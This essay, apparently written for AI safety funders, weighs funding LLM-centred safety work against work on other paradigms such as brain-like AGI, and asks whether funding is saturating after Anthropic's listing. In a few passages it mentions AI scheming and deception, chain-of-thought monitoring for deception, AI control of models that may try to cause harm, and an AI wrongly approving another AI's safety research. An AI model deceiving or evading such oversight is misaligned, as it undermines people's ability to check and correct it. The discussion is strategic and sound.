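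This is why Byrnes thinks safety researchers have to start before the system exists. He expects no period in which companies deploy a weaker version and learn from its failures. He also expects the new systems to be much more prone to scheming and deception than LLMs, and he thinks tens of thousands of groups around the world could train one. He guesses, without much confidence, that AGI will arrive in 5 to 25 years.

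The brain is good evidence that such an algorithm exists, but much weaker evidence for the other claims. A compact design can still take people a long time to find, and the first working version may need far more computing power than the best one. Byrnes does not defend his computing estimate in the essay, and says it depends on many opinions about what the brain computes. A funder can therefore take the new paradigm seriously without accepting that it will arrive with almost no warning.

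### Whether language models get there first

Byrnes and most of the field disagree mainly about how likely LLMs are to become transformative before anyone finds a better algorithm. If they do, the better algorithm may not matter for this choice, even if it exists. Byrnes believes LLMs will never reach superintelligence, however companies train them or whatever tools they add. He does not argue for this in *Foom & Doom 1*, but says everyone should find out quite soon whether he is right. He also concedes he could be wrong and does not want to discourage people from preparing for LLMs.

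The evidence since then has mostly gone against Byrnes. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) describes capabilities as still growing exponentially early in the year, perhaps with a recent acceleration as developers began to use AI to build AI. METR also guesses that AI caused most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic. Byrnes expected LLMs to be useful research tools in the same category as Google or the programming library PyTorch, but if METR's guess is right, they already do more than that.

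None of this shows that LLMs can pass his test. An AI that greatly speeds up research inside a company, where people choose the projects and notice the mistakes, might still fail to run a company alone. But an LLM could have transformative effects without coming close to passing the test, so a funder should not treat failure on it as ruling out scenario A.

Someone who accepts the AI Futures forecasters' 35 to 65% chance of expert-beating AI before 2028, and assumes that any such system would be an LLM, has 35 to 65% left for everything else. If she splits that evenly between later LLMs and other paradigms, she gives other paradigms roughly 18 to 33%. That range is well above the threshold without spillover and straddles the 24% threshold with a 20% spillover.

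Another objection is that somebody would already have found a much better algorithm if one existed, since it would be worth a fortune. Byrnes accepts that profitable technologies rarely appear long after they first become possible, but he gives exceptions, including wheels on suitcases and the original Bitcoin. He also points out that mathematicians have not proved the Riemann hypothesis despite a $1 million prize, and that the proof might still be short. These examples make a late discovery plausible, but they do little to show that it will come before LLMs reach the same point.

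The blogger Scott Alexander tries to estimate when it might come in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, published in May 2026. He uses *Lindy's law*, a rule of thumb under which things that have lasted a long time will probably last a long time more. If t years have passed without a successor, the chance of waiting at least another s years is

t ÷ (t + s).

The design behind LLMs dates from 2017, nine years earlier. The chance of waiting at least three more years for something equally important is 9 ÷ 12, or 75%, so the chance of it arriving sooner is 25%. For an advance as large as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the same calculation gives a 25% chance within about five years. He thinks the real wait will probably be shorter because the number of AI researchers has grown so fast and AI may soon help.

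The estimate uses almost no information about AI except two dates, and an advance as important as the LLM would not automatically lead to AGI. Still, it is a good answer to the people he is addressing, who say AGI must be far away because it needs a new paradigm. It also strengthens the case for funding work on other paradigms, since their safety problems could become urgent within a few years.

Alexander also expects a new paradigm to cause less disruption than Byrnes does. He argues that the leading companies will risk little on alternatives as long as larger LLMs keep getting better. If progress stalls, he expects them to spend a few confused months trying existing proposals, after which progress will resume where LLMs stopped, at about the same rate. Byrnes instead expects a sudden jump in ability, brought about by researchers who experiment with small models and publish openly.

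Neither account leaves safety researchers much time to switch fields. Alexander's at least begins with a visible stall, from which LLM researchers would know that they need to move. But they could not learn a new field in a few months, so some of the work would have to be done beforehand in either case.

A long stall in LLM progress despite much larger training runs would make another paradigm seem more likely, as would a small non-LLM system that learned varied new tasks in hours with little computing power. An LLM that ran a long and unfamiliar project without human help would make another paradigm seem less likely. The lack of impressive brain-like systems today is weak evidence either way, because Byrnes predicts that they will look irrelevant until shortly before they become dangerous.

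### Whether present methods would carry over

The amount of spillover depends on how different the new system is. Alexander compares paradigms to species with common ancestors. He thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning. Even well-known critics of LLMs, he notes, do not want to start from scratch. Yann LeCun thinks the first AGI may come from deep learning without being an LLM, and Gary Marcus expects a combination of deep learning and something else. One reader of Byrnes's essay, who has worked on models of part of the brain below the cortex, expects an LLM with additions, which would be even closer to current systems.

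If the additions to language models are minor, most present work would still be useful and there would hardly be a separate scenario to fund. Byrnes expects AI that differs much more from language models, in which case whether present work is still useful depends on the method.

Work on an LLM's written reasoning would carry over least. Some safety teams read this *chain of thought* for signs of deception, which they could not do with a system that does not reason in words. Iterative alignment might carry over poorly too. According to Arb Research, it assumes, among other things, that models learn roughly human concepts, which LLMs get from human text. A brain-like AI could also learn what people value by reading, but it would not necessarily care about those values.

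Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained model, is a harder case. An agenda that Arb calls High-Actuation Spaces starts from the worry that two common methods, probes and steering, will not transfer to AI built on different hardware. *Probes* are small programs that detect a concept in a model's internal activity, and *steering* changes that activity to alter the model's behaviour. Both rely on the AI being linear algebra run on graphics chips. This worry applies less to Byrnes's scenario, because he thinks a graphics card would be enough to run the new AI.

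There is some evidence that interpretability can work on neural networks other than language models. Arb's list includes research that found a planning process inside a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, and research that extracted concepts from the chess program AlphaZero. Researchers could study these networks after training had finished, but a system that keeps learning new skills while in use might change faster than anyone could interpret it.

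Tests of dangerous abilities should transfer better, since a tester can give the same task to any system that can attempt it. The same is true of *AI control*, which looks for ways to get useful work safely from an AI that may be trying to cause harm. Both need a period in which people can use the system under supervision. Alexander's scenario probably includes such a period, but in Byrnes's the system may become superintelligent before anyone outside a small team has tested it.

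The two scenarios also have different implications for governance. If leading companies adopt the new paradigm and train it in their data centres, as Alexander expects, then regulating those companies and monitoring their data centres would still help. If one graphics card is enough to build the system, monitoring data centres would miss most of the people who could build it, and Byrnes thinks such monitoring would be only marginally useful.

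He also worries that campaigns against LLMs could backfire. Researchers who want to replace LLMs with something more powerful can agree with the campaigners that LLMs are bad and present their own work as the safer choice, and he thinks most of them would be sincere. To the extent that campaigns backfire in this way, LLM-centred advocacy has negative spillover.

A funder can turn such judgements into a rough number. Suppose 500 people work on iterative alignment, 150 on reverse engineering, and 300 on evaluations, red-teaming and safeguards. If 10% of the first group's work would carry over and 30% of the rest, the overall spillover is about 19%, close to the 20% used above. If the shares are 2% and 10%, spillover is about 6% and the threshold falls to between 10 and 11%. These shares are guesses, but the difference between them is large enough to change the decision of a funder who gives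 other paradigms a 15% chance.

Work on LLMs could also help prepare for the next paradigm if LLMs discover it themselves. Making LLMs trustworthy could then be the best preparation, because the same systems could also study the new paradigm's dangers. Byrnes, however, expects humans to make the discovery, with LLMs as helpful tools. Even if LLMs did make it, he is not sure he would care, because most of the field already works on the world before the change and he wants people to think about the world after it.

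His second reply is only partly convincing. The new paradigm's dangers would be the same whoever discovered it, but trustworthy AI researchers could do much of the work to address them. LLMs good enough to find a new paradigm may still not be good enough at alignment, or trustworthy enough, to make it safe. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* reports that models have become better aligned as they have become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes.

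Researchers could get better evidence about spillover now, and fairly cheaply. They could try methods developed on LLMs, with as few changes as possible, on systems that learn in other ways, including ones that keep learning while in use. They could then compare the results with those of specialists in those systems. If the LLM methods did nearly as well, a funder would have much less reason to pay for separate work. The comparison would be less informative about Byrnes's scenario, because nobody can yet test the algorithm he has in mind.

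### Working on a system nobody has built

Some people think there is little point in working on another paradigm now, even though they accept that one is fairly likely and that LLM methods would not transfer to it. Researchers can run an experiment on an LLM and see within days whether an idea works. With an unknown system, they may spend years on a problem that never comes up.

Byrnes replies that brain-like AI is only partly unknown. He expects it to combine a form of *reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns from rewards, with a model of the world that the system uses to plan. Researchers already understand simpler systems of this kind well enough to rule out some hopes about how they would behave. If MuZero, a game-playing program, got a reward of zero whatever it did, it would act randomly forever and never try to be kind to the other characters. So he thinks people can already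 study which rewards would make a brain-like system care about humans.

The human brain is a working example, because most people care about others to some extent. Byrnes wants to find the inborn circuits behind social and moral instincts, and perhaps adapt some of them for AI. He thinks these circuits are mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, while the learning algorithm that would make AI powerful is mainly in the cortex. This matters to a funder because research on the cortex could hasten the powerful AI she is worried about. Byrnes wants people to work out how to give an AI good motives before anyone works out how the cortex learns.

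Agent foundations research looks for results that apply to any agent, so it doesn't require guessing an AI's design. It is also further from practical use. Nesov gives it as an example of research that people could leave unfinished for AI systems to complete, whereas LLM interpretability and AI control are more likely to have uses soon.

One reader of his post guessed that short timelines make such long-term research about ten times less useful, since the same hours could go to safety work on existing systems. If that tenfold reduction applied to all work on other paradigms, the threshold without spillover would rise from 5% to 34%. The same reader worried that the current direction of agent foundations may be wrong, and that handing it to AI researchers could then entrench bad ideas.

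Another reader pointed out that the AI systems would have to be told to pursue the research. If leaders at AI companies do not respect an agenda, they may give it no computing power, so its supporters should spend more time now explaining why it matters. Someone else answered that outside researchers could do the work as long as at least one leading company sells access to its best models. The case for persuading company leaders is stronger if computing power becomes the main constraint, because the companies would then keep most of it for their own projects.

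Tractability is the hardest of these factors to estimate. So few people have worked on other paradigms that a lack of results is only weak evidence that they are intractable. Small experiments could help funders judge. For example, if someone proposes a reward that should make a brain-like AI care about people, researchers can build a toy version with existing reinforcement learning methods and check whether it behaves as predicted in new situations. Success with several quite different learning algorithms would suggest that the idea does not depend on details nobody knows yet. If each algorithm required a new theory, it would seem more sensible to wait until the design is clearer.

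For agent foundations, a useful sign would be a theorem that led someone to change how they design or test a real system. A funder can also ask other specialists whether they use the results, and whether a capable person would join the work if the funder paid for it. Brain-like AGI safety has one to five people, so a single good applicant could enlarge the field by at least a fifth, but this would help only if the existing researchers have a problem that a newcomer could take on.

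## Whether AI safety funding is reaching saturation

A scenario reaches *saturation* when extra resources for it achieve much less than earlier resources did. Many people in AI safety expect donations to the field to grow more than tenfold within a few years, mostly from people and institutions that own large stakes in AI companies. If the field can't use that much money well, a funder should expect her next grant to achieve less than her past grants did.

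### What saturation would look like

The most direct sign of saturation would be a decline in the quality of the weakest proposals a funder accepts. The funder can check this by asking reviewers to score the weakest proposals it accepted this year and three years ago, mixed together with the dates removed. If the recent ones score much lower, the funder's returns have fallen. Few funders seem to do this, and relying on memory is less accurate because a funder's standards can change along with the proposals.

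Unspent money is a sign of saturation only if people have looked hard for good projects and failed to find them. Donors may instead be waiting for a tax date, unable to sell their shares yet, or without anyone to read the good proposals they have.

Pay can rise without a matching rise in output. Suppose a field spends $200 million a year on 1,000 researchers, or $200,000 each. Its budget doubles, pay rises to $320,000, and the field now employs 1,250 people. The average cost per researcher has gone up by 60%, which looks tolerable. But the second $200 million bought only 250 extra researchers, at $800,000 each, so the extra money achieved a quarter as much per dollar as the original budget. (If the higher pay also attracted better researchers, the decline is smaller than the headcount implies.)

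Finally, several groups may work on the same project without knowing about each other. This is a bad sign if comparing plans would have led them to choose other projects, and a worse one if they compare plans and still can't think of anything else worth doing.

Total spending indicates saturation only in relation to how fast returns fall as funding grows, and that rate is disputed. A field may run out of excellent projects at $5 million a year or still have many unfunded at $1 billion.

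The failure of a research method does not show that a field is saturated. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said it would give less priority to *sparse autoencoders*, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, each of which ideally corresponds to one concept. The team had used them to detect harmful intent in users' requests, and simple probes worked better. Many groups were working on sparse autoencoders at the time, but crowding does not explain the result, because the tool would have done just as badly if only one team had ever studied it. The result lowered the value of further work on that method and, if anything, raised the value of work on alternatives.

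### How much money is coming

The expected increase depends heavily on Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It listed its shares in New York on 19 November 2026. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Enter Nasdaq-100 Alongside December Reconstitution* (2026), it sold them at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, or $93.5 billion after the underwriters used their option to buy more. The offering valued the company at around $1.5 trillion.

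The share price has since fallen from a strong opening to below $83 and then recovered, according to The Standard's *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026). *Anthropic Aktie* (2026), a report on a German investment site, puts the 3 December close at $121.04, the highest so far.

Four pools of Anthropic shares are meant for charity. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) sets out the terms of each and cites estimates by the news site TechCrunch for the staff pledges and the company's match. The values below are in billions of dollars, adjusted to the two share prices.

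| Pool | At $83 | At $121.04 | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | 112 | 163 | Not legally binding; shares locked for up to a year, with some eligible for release after about six months |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 70 | 102 | Holds its shares; no timetable for giving |
| Staff pledges | 20 | 29 | Most staff can't sell or give most of their shares until spring 2027 |
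| Company match for staff pledges | 46 | 68 | Paid in shares, so its value moves with the price |

All of this is paper wealth. In October, Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, valued the founders' pledge at the price private investors had last paid. By early December the pledge was worth about twice as much, though the founders had not promised any more shares. Its value could halve just as quickly. In its filing for the listing, Anthropic calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not settled the amounts, dates or recipients.

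The grants paid so far are tiny by comparison. Canelakes reports that Anthropic has promised $50 million to San Francisco Bay Area charities, of which the first $500,000 went to a food bank and three other local causes. It has also committed $200 million to work on AI's effects on jobs and $150 million to a fellowship that places early-career workers at non-profits. The payment closest to AI safety is $40 million this year to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards.

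Much of the money may never go to AI safety. Anthropic explains in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) that it does its safety research in-house because that work also has commercial value. The possible uses it mentions for the new fund are large donations to traditional non-profits, payments to particular groups of people, and help for workers displaced by AI. The fund's shares cannot pay for lobbying or political giving, which rules out part of AI governance work.

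The founders' priorities are also unclear. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that the US Treasury Secretary said at least one founder will soon donate to a government savings programme for children. Many of the founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism, which makes substantial support for AI safety likely, but the movement also gives to global health and animal welfare.

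The other large pool belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* puts the foundation's stake at 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion when OpenAI restructured in 2025. The foundation already owns this stake, so it doesn't have to wait for founders to fulfill a pledge, but it still has to turn shares into cash before it can spend on this scale.

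The founders' pledge has a headline value of $163 billion, but how much AI safety gets each year depends heavily on how fast they give the money away and what share goes to the field. If they give it away evenly over twenty years and 10% goes to AI safety, the field gets about $0.8 billion a year. If they take ten years and 40% goes to AI safety, it gets about $6.5 billion a year.

### A model of what the field could absorb

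*AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026), a scenario model posted in July 2026, tries to trace money from donors' shares to grants. It starts with the donors' gross wealth, then estimates how much of it they can turn into cash, how much of that they will pay out each year, and what fraction will go to AI safety in a strict sense. It then compares the result with the field's *absorptive capacity*, the amount of money a field can spend well in a year, given its people, organisations and grantmakers.

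| Year | Money available for AI safety | Amount the field could use well |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.22bn (actual baseline) | – |
| 2027 | $0.41bn | – |
| 2028 | $6.84bn | $0.92bn |
| 2033 | $6.84bn | All of it, for the first time |
| 2035 | About $6.84bn | $14.86bn |

Funding rises almost seventeenfold between 2027 and 2028 and then stays roughly flat, while the field's capacity to spend it grows slowly. About $20 billion accumulates between 2028 and 2032 that funders would have to hold or spend on building capacity. For comparison, Coefficient Giving has directed a little over $8 billion across all its causes since 2014.

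PierreChuzeville calls this a scenario model rather than a forecast, and its main assumptions are easy to question:

- The whole base-case sum comes from two sources, the Anthropic founders ($3.68 billion a year) and the OpenAI Foundation ($3.17 billion). Anthropic's staff and the funders who support the field today are not in it.
- Both sources become able to spend in 2028.
- The founders send AI safety an amount equal to 4.7% of their modelled $78 billion every year. If they gave away a tenth of their money each year, that would mean almost half of all their giving.
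- The OpenAI Foundation, with a modelled $221 billion, sends AI safety about 1.4% a year.
- The field can use $0.92 billion well in 2028, about four times what it received in 2025, and its capacity then grows by almost 50% a year on average.

The listing has made some of these inputs out of date. At the $83 price, the founders' pledge was already worth 43% more than the model's founder pool. Scaling their annual giving to match would raise the yearly total to about $8.4 billion and the backlog by 2032 to about $28 billion. The amount the field could use well in 2028 would stay at $0.92 billion, because a higher share price doesn't increase the number of trained people. The money could also arrive sooner, since the longest lock-up on the founders' shares ends in November 2027.

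The capacity assumption affects the result more, and it has the least evidence behind it. If capacity started at $0.92 billion and grew by 20% a year, Arb Research's estimate of the field's growth, the field couldn't absorb $6.84 billion until 2039, and the backlog by 2032 would be about $27 billion. But if AI safety could use $5 billion well in 2028, there would barely be a problem.

A funder can't use the model to find out whether the field is saturated, because the answer is one of its inputs. The model still illustrates how large the mismatch could be. On its figures, even if donations to AI safety were only a third of the base case, they would be about $2.3 billion in 2028, two and a half times what the field could use well.

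### The people who choose and supervise projects

The best available evidence about the last few years comes from Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, and it suggests that funding is not reaching saturation. Its grants for technical AI safety grew from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025, while the team making them tripled in size. Julian Hazell, who works there, has said that the spread of impact per dollar stayed about the same. If good projects had already been scarce when grants totaled $40 million, the next $100 million should have gone to visibly worse ones.

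That result is Coefficient Giving's own judgement, and its staff have to estimate impact long before anyone can observe it. The result also covers only one year. A funder with too few staff builds up a queue of good proposals, and its returns can stay flat while it works through them. Once the queue is gone, returns may fall quickly.

Coefficient Giving said in its review of 2024 that it had spent too slowly on technical safety, partly because it had trouble hiring senior staff. Tyler John, a former grantmaker there, has said that he regularly saw proposals that were plausibly good enough to fund get rejected or delayed too long because nobody had time to evaluate them properly. If the rejected proposals were good enough to fund, the field still had uses for more money.

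Coefficient Giving has also estimated that the AI safety projects it recommends to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollar from Good Ventures, the foundation that provides most of its money. The gap exists largely because Good Ventures can't or won't fund some kinds of work, such as political campaigns, so it isn't good evidence of falling returns. A donor without those restrictions would get a higher return.

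Grantmakers are in short supply. In late 2025 Coefficient Giving had three people investigating technical safety grants, or about $47 million per person. Hazell guesses that 30 to 60 people in the world do serious AI safety grantmaking. At Coefficient Giving's rate, giving away $0.92 billion a year would take about 20 grantmakers, and giving away $6.84 billion would take about 150. Finding another hundred good grantmakers would be difficult, but it is a far smaller task than finding the thousands of people needed to do the work they would fund. Large grants to established groups take much less time per dollar than small grants to newcomers, so 150 is probably too low for a funder who wants to support neglected scenarios.

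Prizes need fewer grantmakers because the donor pays only for a result. The Ansari X Prize offered $10 million for a privately built spacecraft that could carry people, and the competing teams together spent more than $100 million trying to win it. Prizes work when a judge can recognise success. A tool that finds hidden behaviour deliberately planted in a model could be judged this way, since the person who planted the behaviour knows the answer. A prize for making superintelligence safe would be hard to judge. Prizes also don't create researchers, so a large one may mostly draw people away from other safety projects.

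Research supervision is harder to expand. New AI safety researchers often train through fellowships, working with an experienced mentor for a few months. Suppose a programme has 40 mentors who each take three fellows a year, and that one fellow in ten is ready to mentor three years later. Doubling the stipend budget would not add any places. The number of mentors would grow by about 20% a year in the long run, whatever the budget. At that rate, it would take almost four years to double the number of places, and nearly eleven to expand it as much as the July model requires between 2028 and 2033.

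Funders can loosen this limit in less direct ways. They can pay experienced researchers in other fields to retrain, or free up mentors' time by hiring people to handle their administration. They can also pay a mentor to take a fourth fellow, though the other three would get somewhat less attention.

A 5% acceptance rate doesn't show that an AI safety fellowship is turning away excellent people, because most of those it rejects may be unsuitable. A better test of whether more places would be useful is to compare the fellows who were barely admitted with the top-ranked ones a few years later. If the two groups do about as well, then either there are many good applicants or the selectors can't tell applicants apart. In both cases the next few places should be worth about as much as the average place, provided there are mentors for them. If the barely admitted fellows do much worse, more places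 would mostly admit people who achieve little.

A shortage of managers can similarly limit how fast an organisation grows. If each manager can supervise eight researchers, a group of 40 that wants to double needs five more managers. It may have to promote five of its best researchers, losing their research in the first months while the newcomers are still learning. A grant that lets a group double in a year can therefore reduce its output at first, which matters much more if transformative AI arrives in 2028 than if it arrives in 2040.

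Charities in other fields are preparing for the same donors. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has spent months looking for what could stop it from growing quickly, according to KSL. One barrier was that recipients need mobile phones, so it raised money to build a phone supply chain before the donations arrive. Kumar Garg, who runs Renaissance Philanthropy, told the same reporter that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard." The equivalent in AI safety would be to train mentors and grantmakers in 2027 for money that might come in 2028.

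Preparing for future funding can go wrong. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, AI safety lost a large new source of funding, and organisations that had grown in expectation of more money had to compete for less. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a charity for wild animals, says effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on one funder. The Anthropic founders and the OpenAI Foundation are separate funders, but a fall in the value of AI companies would reduce what both can give. A funder who pays for training can limit the damage by favouring skills that are useful elsewhere and setting aside several years' salaries before people leave their jobs.

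### Why AI investment is a poor yardstick

People who doubt that AI safety funding is near saturation often compare it with funding in the rest of the industry. Anthropic's listing alone raised $93.5 billion, more than 400 times the July model's estimate of $0.22 billion for AI safety funding in 2025.

That ratio does not measure the return on the next safety grant. If investment in AI doubled and nothing else changed, safety spending would be half as large relative to the industry, but funders would have the same researchers and proposals to choose from, and the next grant would produce the same research. PierreChuzeville similarly argues that comparing new AI donations with the $617 billion Americans gave to charity in 2025 gives a sense of scale but does not show how much money one field can use.

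Investment in AI can raise or lower the value of safety grants. If it brings dangerous systems closer or makes them more numerous, the stakes may rise. But it also pushes up the price of researchers and computing power, and a safety organisation that has to match AI companies' salaries gets less work for its money. A very high ratio of AI investment to safety funding may therefore go together with a low marginal return on safety grants.

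A better argument is that the people at AI companies and in university laboratories who already have most of the technical skills far outnumber the 620 or so safety researchers in the September 2025 headcount. The shortage of safety researchers is therefore probably a shortage of people with the right interests, training and supervision, which money and time can fix. This is a fair reason to expect that the field could eventually spend several billion dollars a year well, but a weak reason to expect that it could do so by 2028.

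### Paying for research without hiring researchers

Everything so far assumes that funding more research means hiring more people. If AI systems can do safety research, a funder could buy computing power instead, and the limits on hiring and training would matter much less. The 620 researchers in the headcount could spend the model's entire $6.84 billion if each directed about $11 million of automated work a year.

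If METR's guess about Anthropic is right, AI has already begun to speed up research in at least one company. The guess is about progress in making AI more capable, where researchers can often measure whether a change worked. They can also do this for some safety problems, such as training a detector to catch known cases of deception. For other safety problems, a wrong answer can look exactly like a right one.

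The amount of automated work a field can use depends on how much work people still have to do. Suppose AI can do 80% of the work on a typical project, and humans must do the other 20%, which is choosing the question and checking the result. If the automated part becomes almost instant, each researcher can complete five projects in the time one used to take, or twenty if humans need to do only 5%. Beyond that point, further spending on computing adds nothing, because every researcher is busy choosing and checking.

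| Share of the work AI can do | Projects per researcher, compared with today |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 |
| 80% | 5 |
| 95% | 20 |
| 99% | 100 |

Most of the benefit of automating safety research comes when AI takes over the last few per cent of the work. Once AI does 95% of it, halving the human share would double what the field can produce, while doubling computing power would add nothing. Errors are also most dangerous in this last part of the work, since an AI that wrongly approves another AI's safety research could mislead the whole field. A funder who expects a great deal from automated research should therefore pay for ways to check it, such as problem sets with known answers or teams that plant deliberate mistakes to see whether reviewers find them.

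Even with good checking, more computing power can produce more versions of the same idea. A thousand copies of one model may approach a problem in similar ways, so their results would overlap more than those of a thousand independent researchers. This duplication would lower returns, and it might go unnoticed because it would cost so little. Funders could test for it by giving several hundred copies the same open question and counting the distinct approaches they try.

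Cheap automated research would also change when money is worth spending. If the cost of a unit of research halves every year, $1 million saved for two years buys four times as much work. Saving is worthwhile only if that work still comes in time, so it helps a funder preparing for 2035 much more than one preparing for 2028. The $20 billion backlog in the July model might therefore not be a loss, since some of it could wait until the field can use it better. That depends on donors eventually spending the money, and Canelakes notes that donor-advised funds, the accounts where many Anthropic staff are likely to put their shares, have no annual payout requirement.

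### Saturation in one scenario at a time

A funder choosing between scenarios needs to know which will reach saturation first, and she can't learn that from a figure for the whole field. New donors may well concentrate on the favoured scenario, because people who made their money from language models have good reasons to believe in them. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies non-profits at Cornell University, told The New Indian Express that "nonprofits tend to reorient their programs toward where the money is."

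If nearly all the new money goes to LLM-centred work, returns there should fall fastest, which strengthens the case for funding other scenarios. But smaller areas can absorb much less money. Suppose the field finds good uses for $0.92 billion in 2028 and donors send 5% of it, or $46 million, to work on other paradigms. If brain-like AGI safety has five people who each cost $300,000 a year, the area spends $1.5 million. Doubling within a year would be very fast growth, yet would bring its spending to only $3 million, so its share of the new money could be many times what it can use.

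An additional capable researcher might still contribute more in a neglected scenario than anywhere else, while another $10 million would mostly go unspent. Large donors who want to help neglected scenarios would have to begin years before they can spend much, by funding a few long-term research posts and the time of people who could train others. LLM-centred work, by contrast, has hundreds of researchers and many organisations that could take a large grant next month, so it can use new money quickly even after the marginal return has fallen.

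## How one funder should respond to what others do

The equal-marginal-returns rule gives the best division of a fixed total budget. A single funder controls only part of that total, so she needs to find the best use of her own money given what everyone else will spend. In the earlier example, where A has $95 million and 70% odds and B has $5 million and 30% odds, a donor with $1 million should give all of it to B, even though the best split for the field is 70/30.

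Under logarithmic returns, a funder can add her budget to what others will have spent, decide how she would divide the total if it were all hers, and then give her own money to whatever is underfunded relative to that division. With $1 million, the total is $101 million and B should have $30.3 million. B is $25.3 million short, so she should give it the whole $1 million. She would need to split her money only if she had more than about $36 million.

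A small donor who divides her $1 million grant 70/30 to match her beliefs would therefore achieve only about 40% as much as if she gave it all to B. This calculation holds other people's spending fixed, but they may respond to her grant or be about to make the same one.

### Funders who disagree

Ana has $60 million and thinks scenario A has a 70% chance. Ben has $40 million and thinks it has a 30% chance. If returns are logarithmic and each were the only funder, Ana would put $42 million into A and $18 million into B, while Ben would put $12 million into A and $28 million into B.

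Together, those plans give A $54 million and B $46 million. Ana wants only $30 million in B, so she moves $16 million of her money to A. Ben wants $70 million in B, so he moves all of his money there. Ana then moves her last $2 million to A. A now has $60 million, all from Ana, and B has $40 million, all from Ben. Neither wants to change anything, because Ana still thinks A has too little money and Ben still thinks B does.

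A much smaller disagreement can have the same effect. If each funder had $50 million, odds of 51/49 and 49/51 would be enough for them to fund entirely different scenarios. *Strategic Polarization* (Kalai and Kalai, 2001) gives the example of a married couple, one of whom wants 10% of their income to go to charity and the other 8%. They end up donating 10% and 0%. *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell, 2024) explains that even people with fairly similar preferences typically fund almost entirely different projects. The economist Philip Trammell traces this general result to work by Bergstrom and colleagues in 1986.

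A funder's grants are therefore a poor guide to her beliefs. Someone who supports only LLM-centred work may still give another paradigm a 30% chance but leave it to other funders.

In Ana and Ben's case, the separation doesn't waste any money. The 60/40 split lies between what each of them wants, so any change would please one and disappoint the other. Kalai and Kalai found that in some other situations, a tiny disagreement can cause a very large loss for everyone. In AI safety, the more likely problem is that funding becomes fragile. If Ben loses his fortune, B loses all its funding, and Ana may have no staff who know which of B's projects are worth saving.

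The outcome also depends on who has more money. If Ana has $80 million and Ben gives his $20 million to B, she can get the 70/30 split she wants by giving $70 million to A and $10 million to B. If Ben gave his $20 million to A instead, Ana would give $50 million to A and $30 million to B, and the totals would be the same.

Donors call this kind of offsetting *funging*. When a large funder offsets gifts perfectly, a small donor who sends an extra $1 million to B in effect adds $0.7 million to A and $0.3 million to B. The danger is greatest where one funder supplies much of the money, as Coefficient Giving does in AI safety. Coefficient Giving probably doesn't adjust its grants that precisely, and it can't offset gifts to work it would never have funded. A small donor therefore has the most influence where the large funder can't or won't give.

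### When donors all move at once

Donors who agree can go wrong in a different way. Imagine ten donors with $5 million each who have read the same argument for B. Each correctly calculates that another dollar does eight times as much good in B as in A, and that her own grant won't reverse the order. If they all give to B at once, it will have $55 million. The marginal returns are then

- in B: 0.3 ÷ 55 = 0.0055
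- in A: 0.7 ÷ 95 = 0.0074

B's marginal return has fallen to about three quarters of A's. The donors should have sent B $40 million, so they have overshot by $10 million.

On a logarithmic curve, this mistake loses only about 1% of the possible gain. If donors with $200 million had done the same, they would have lost about 22%. The curve also leaves out how quickly the money arrives. If B can't hire fast enough to use $50 million in a year, its marginal return will fall much further. Donors who then notice the crowding may all leave together, and B's organisations would have to lay off people they had just trained.

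Fear of overshoot can leave B with no funding, because each donor may assume that the other nine will fund it.

Donors who can't talk to each other can avoid both mistakes if each splits her gift in the proportions that the group as a whole should use. Each would give $4 million to B and $1 million to A, bringing B's total to $45 million and A's to $105 million. This is the main exception to the advice that a small donor should choose one scenario, and it applies only if she expects many others to reason as she does at about the same time.

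The ten donors could also give in stages. If each gives $1 million per round and they check the totals between rounds, the first four rounds go to B. B then has $45 million and a slightly lower marginal return than A, so the fifth round goes to A, and the donors reach the same totals without agreeing on anything in advance. However, staged funding is hard on organisations, because a group that has received a fifth of its budget may be unable to offer anyone a two-year contract. It also takes time, and there may not be enough if AI arrives early.

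### Sharing plans without rewarding those who wait

If funders published their grant plans, others could account for money that is already on its way. But publishing can encourage free-riding. GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the "giver's dilemma"* (2014) describes two donors, each willing to fill the same charity's funding gap. Whichever donor first learns of the other's plan has a reason to save her money for something else, so both have a reason to hide their plans and wait.

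GiveWell faced this problem because it advises both ordinary donors and Good Ventures, which was giving more than all the others combined. Good Ventures announced its grants before the main giving season rather than waiting until everyone else had given and then topping up each charity to its target. If it had waited, other donors' choices would have had very little effect on how much each charity received, and some donors might have given less or stopped reporting their gifts.

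The same commitment would give Ben some influence. If Ana fixes a 56/24 split of her $80 million before he acts, he can give his $20 million to B and bring the totals to 56/44. Ana doesn't get her preferred 70/30, but Ben has a reason to give to this field and to be open about his plans.

A large funder can also promise to fill only a fixed share of each funding gap. The promise works less well over several years, according to *Annual 'splitting' of funding gaps can be partial funging* (2016). If the large funder always fills half the gap and a small donor gives $1 million this year, next year's gap may be $1 million smaller. The large funder would then give $0.5 million less, which offsets half the gift.

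Filling the whole gap also has a downside. *How should large donors coordinate with small donors* quotes Holden Karnofsky, a founder of GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, on why the large funder didn't always do so. It fully funded opportunities that it thought were much better than what its last dollar would fund. Where the difference was small, it left room for other donors, because it expected them to spend their money on something worse if it pushed them out. An AI safety funder could use the same test and fill the gap in a neglected scenario herself if the donors she pushed out would probably move to another good one.

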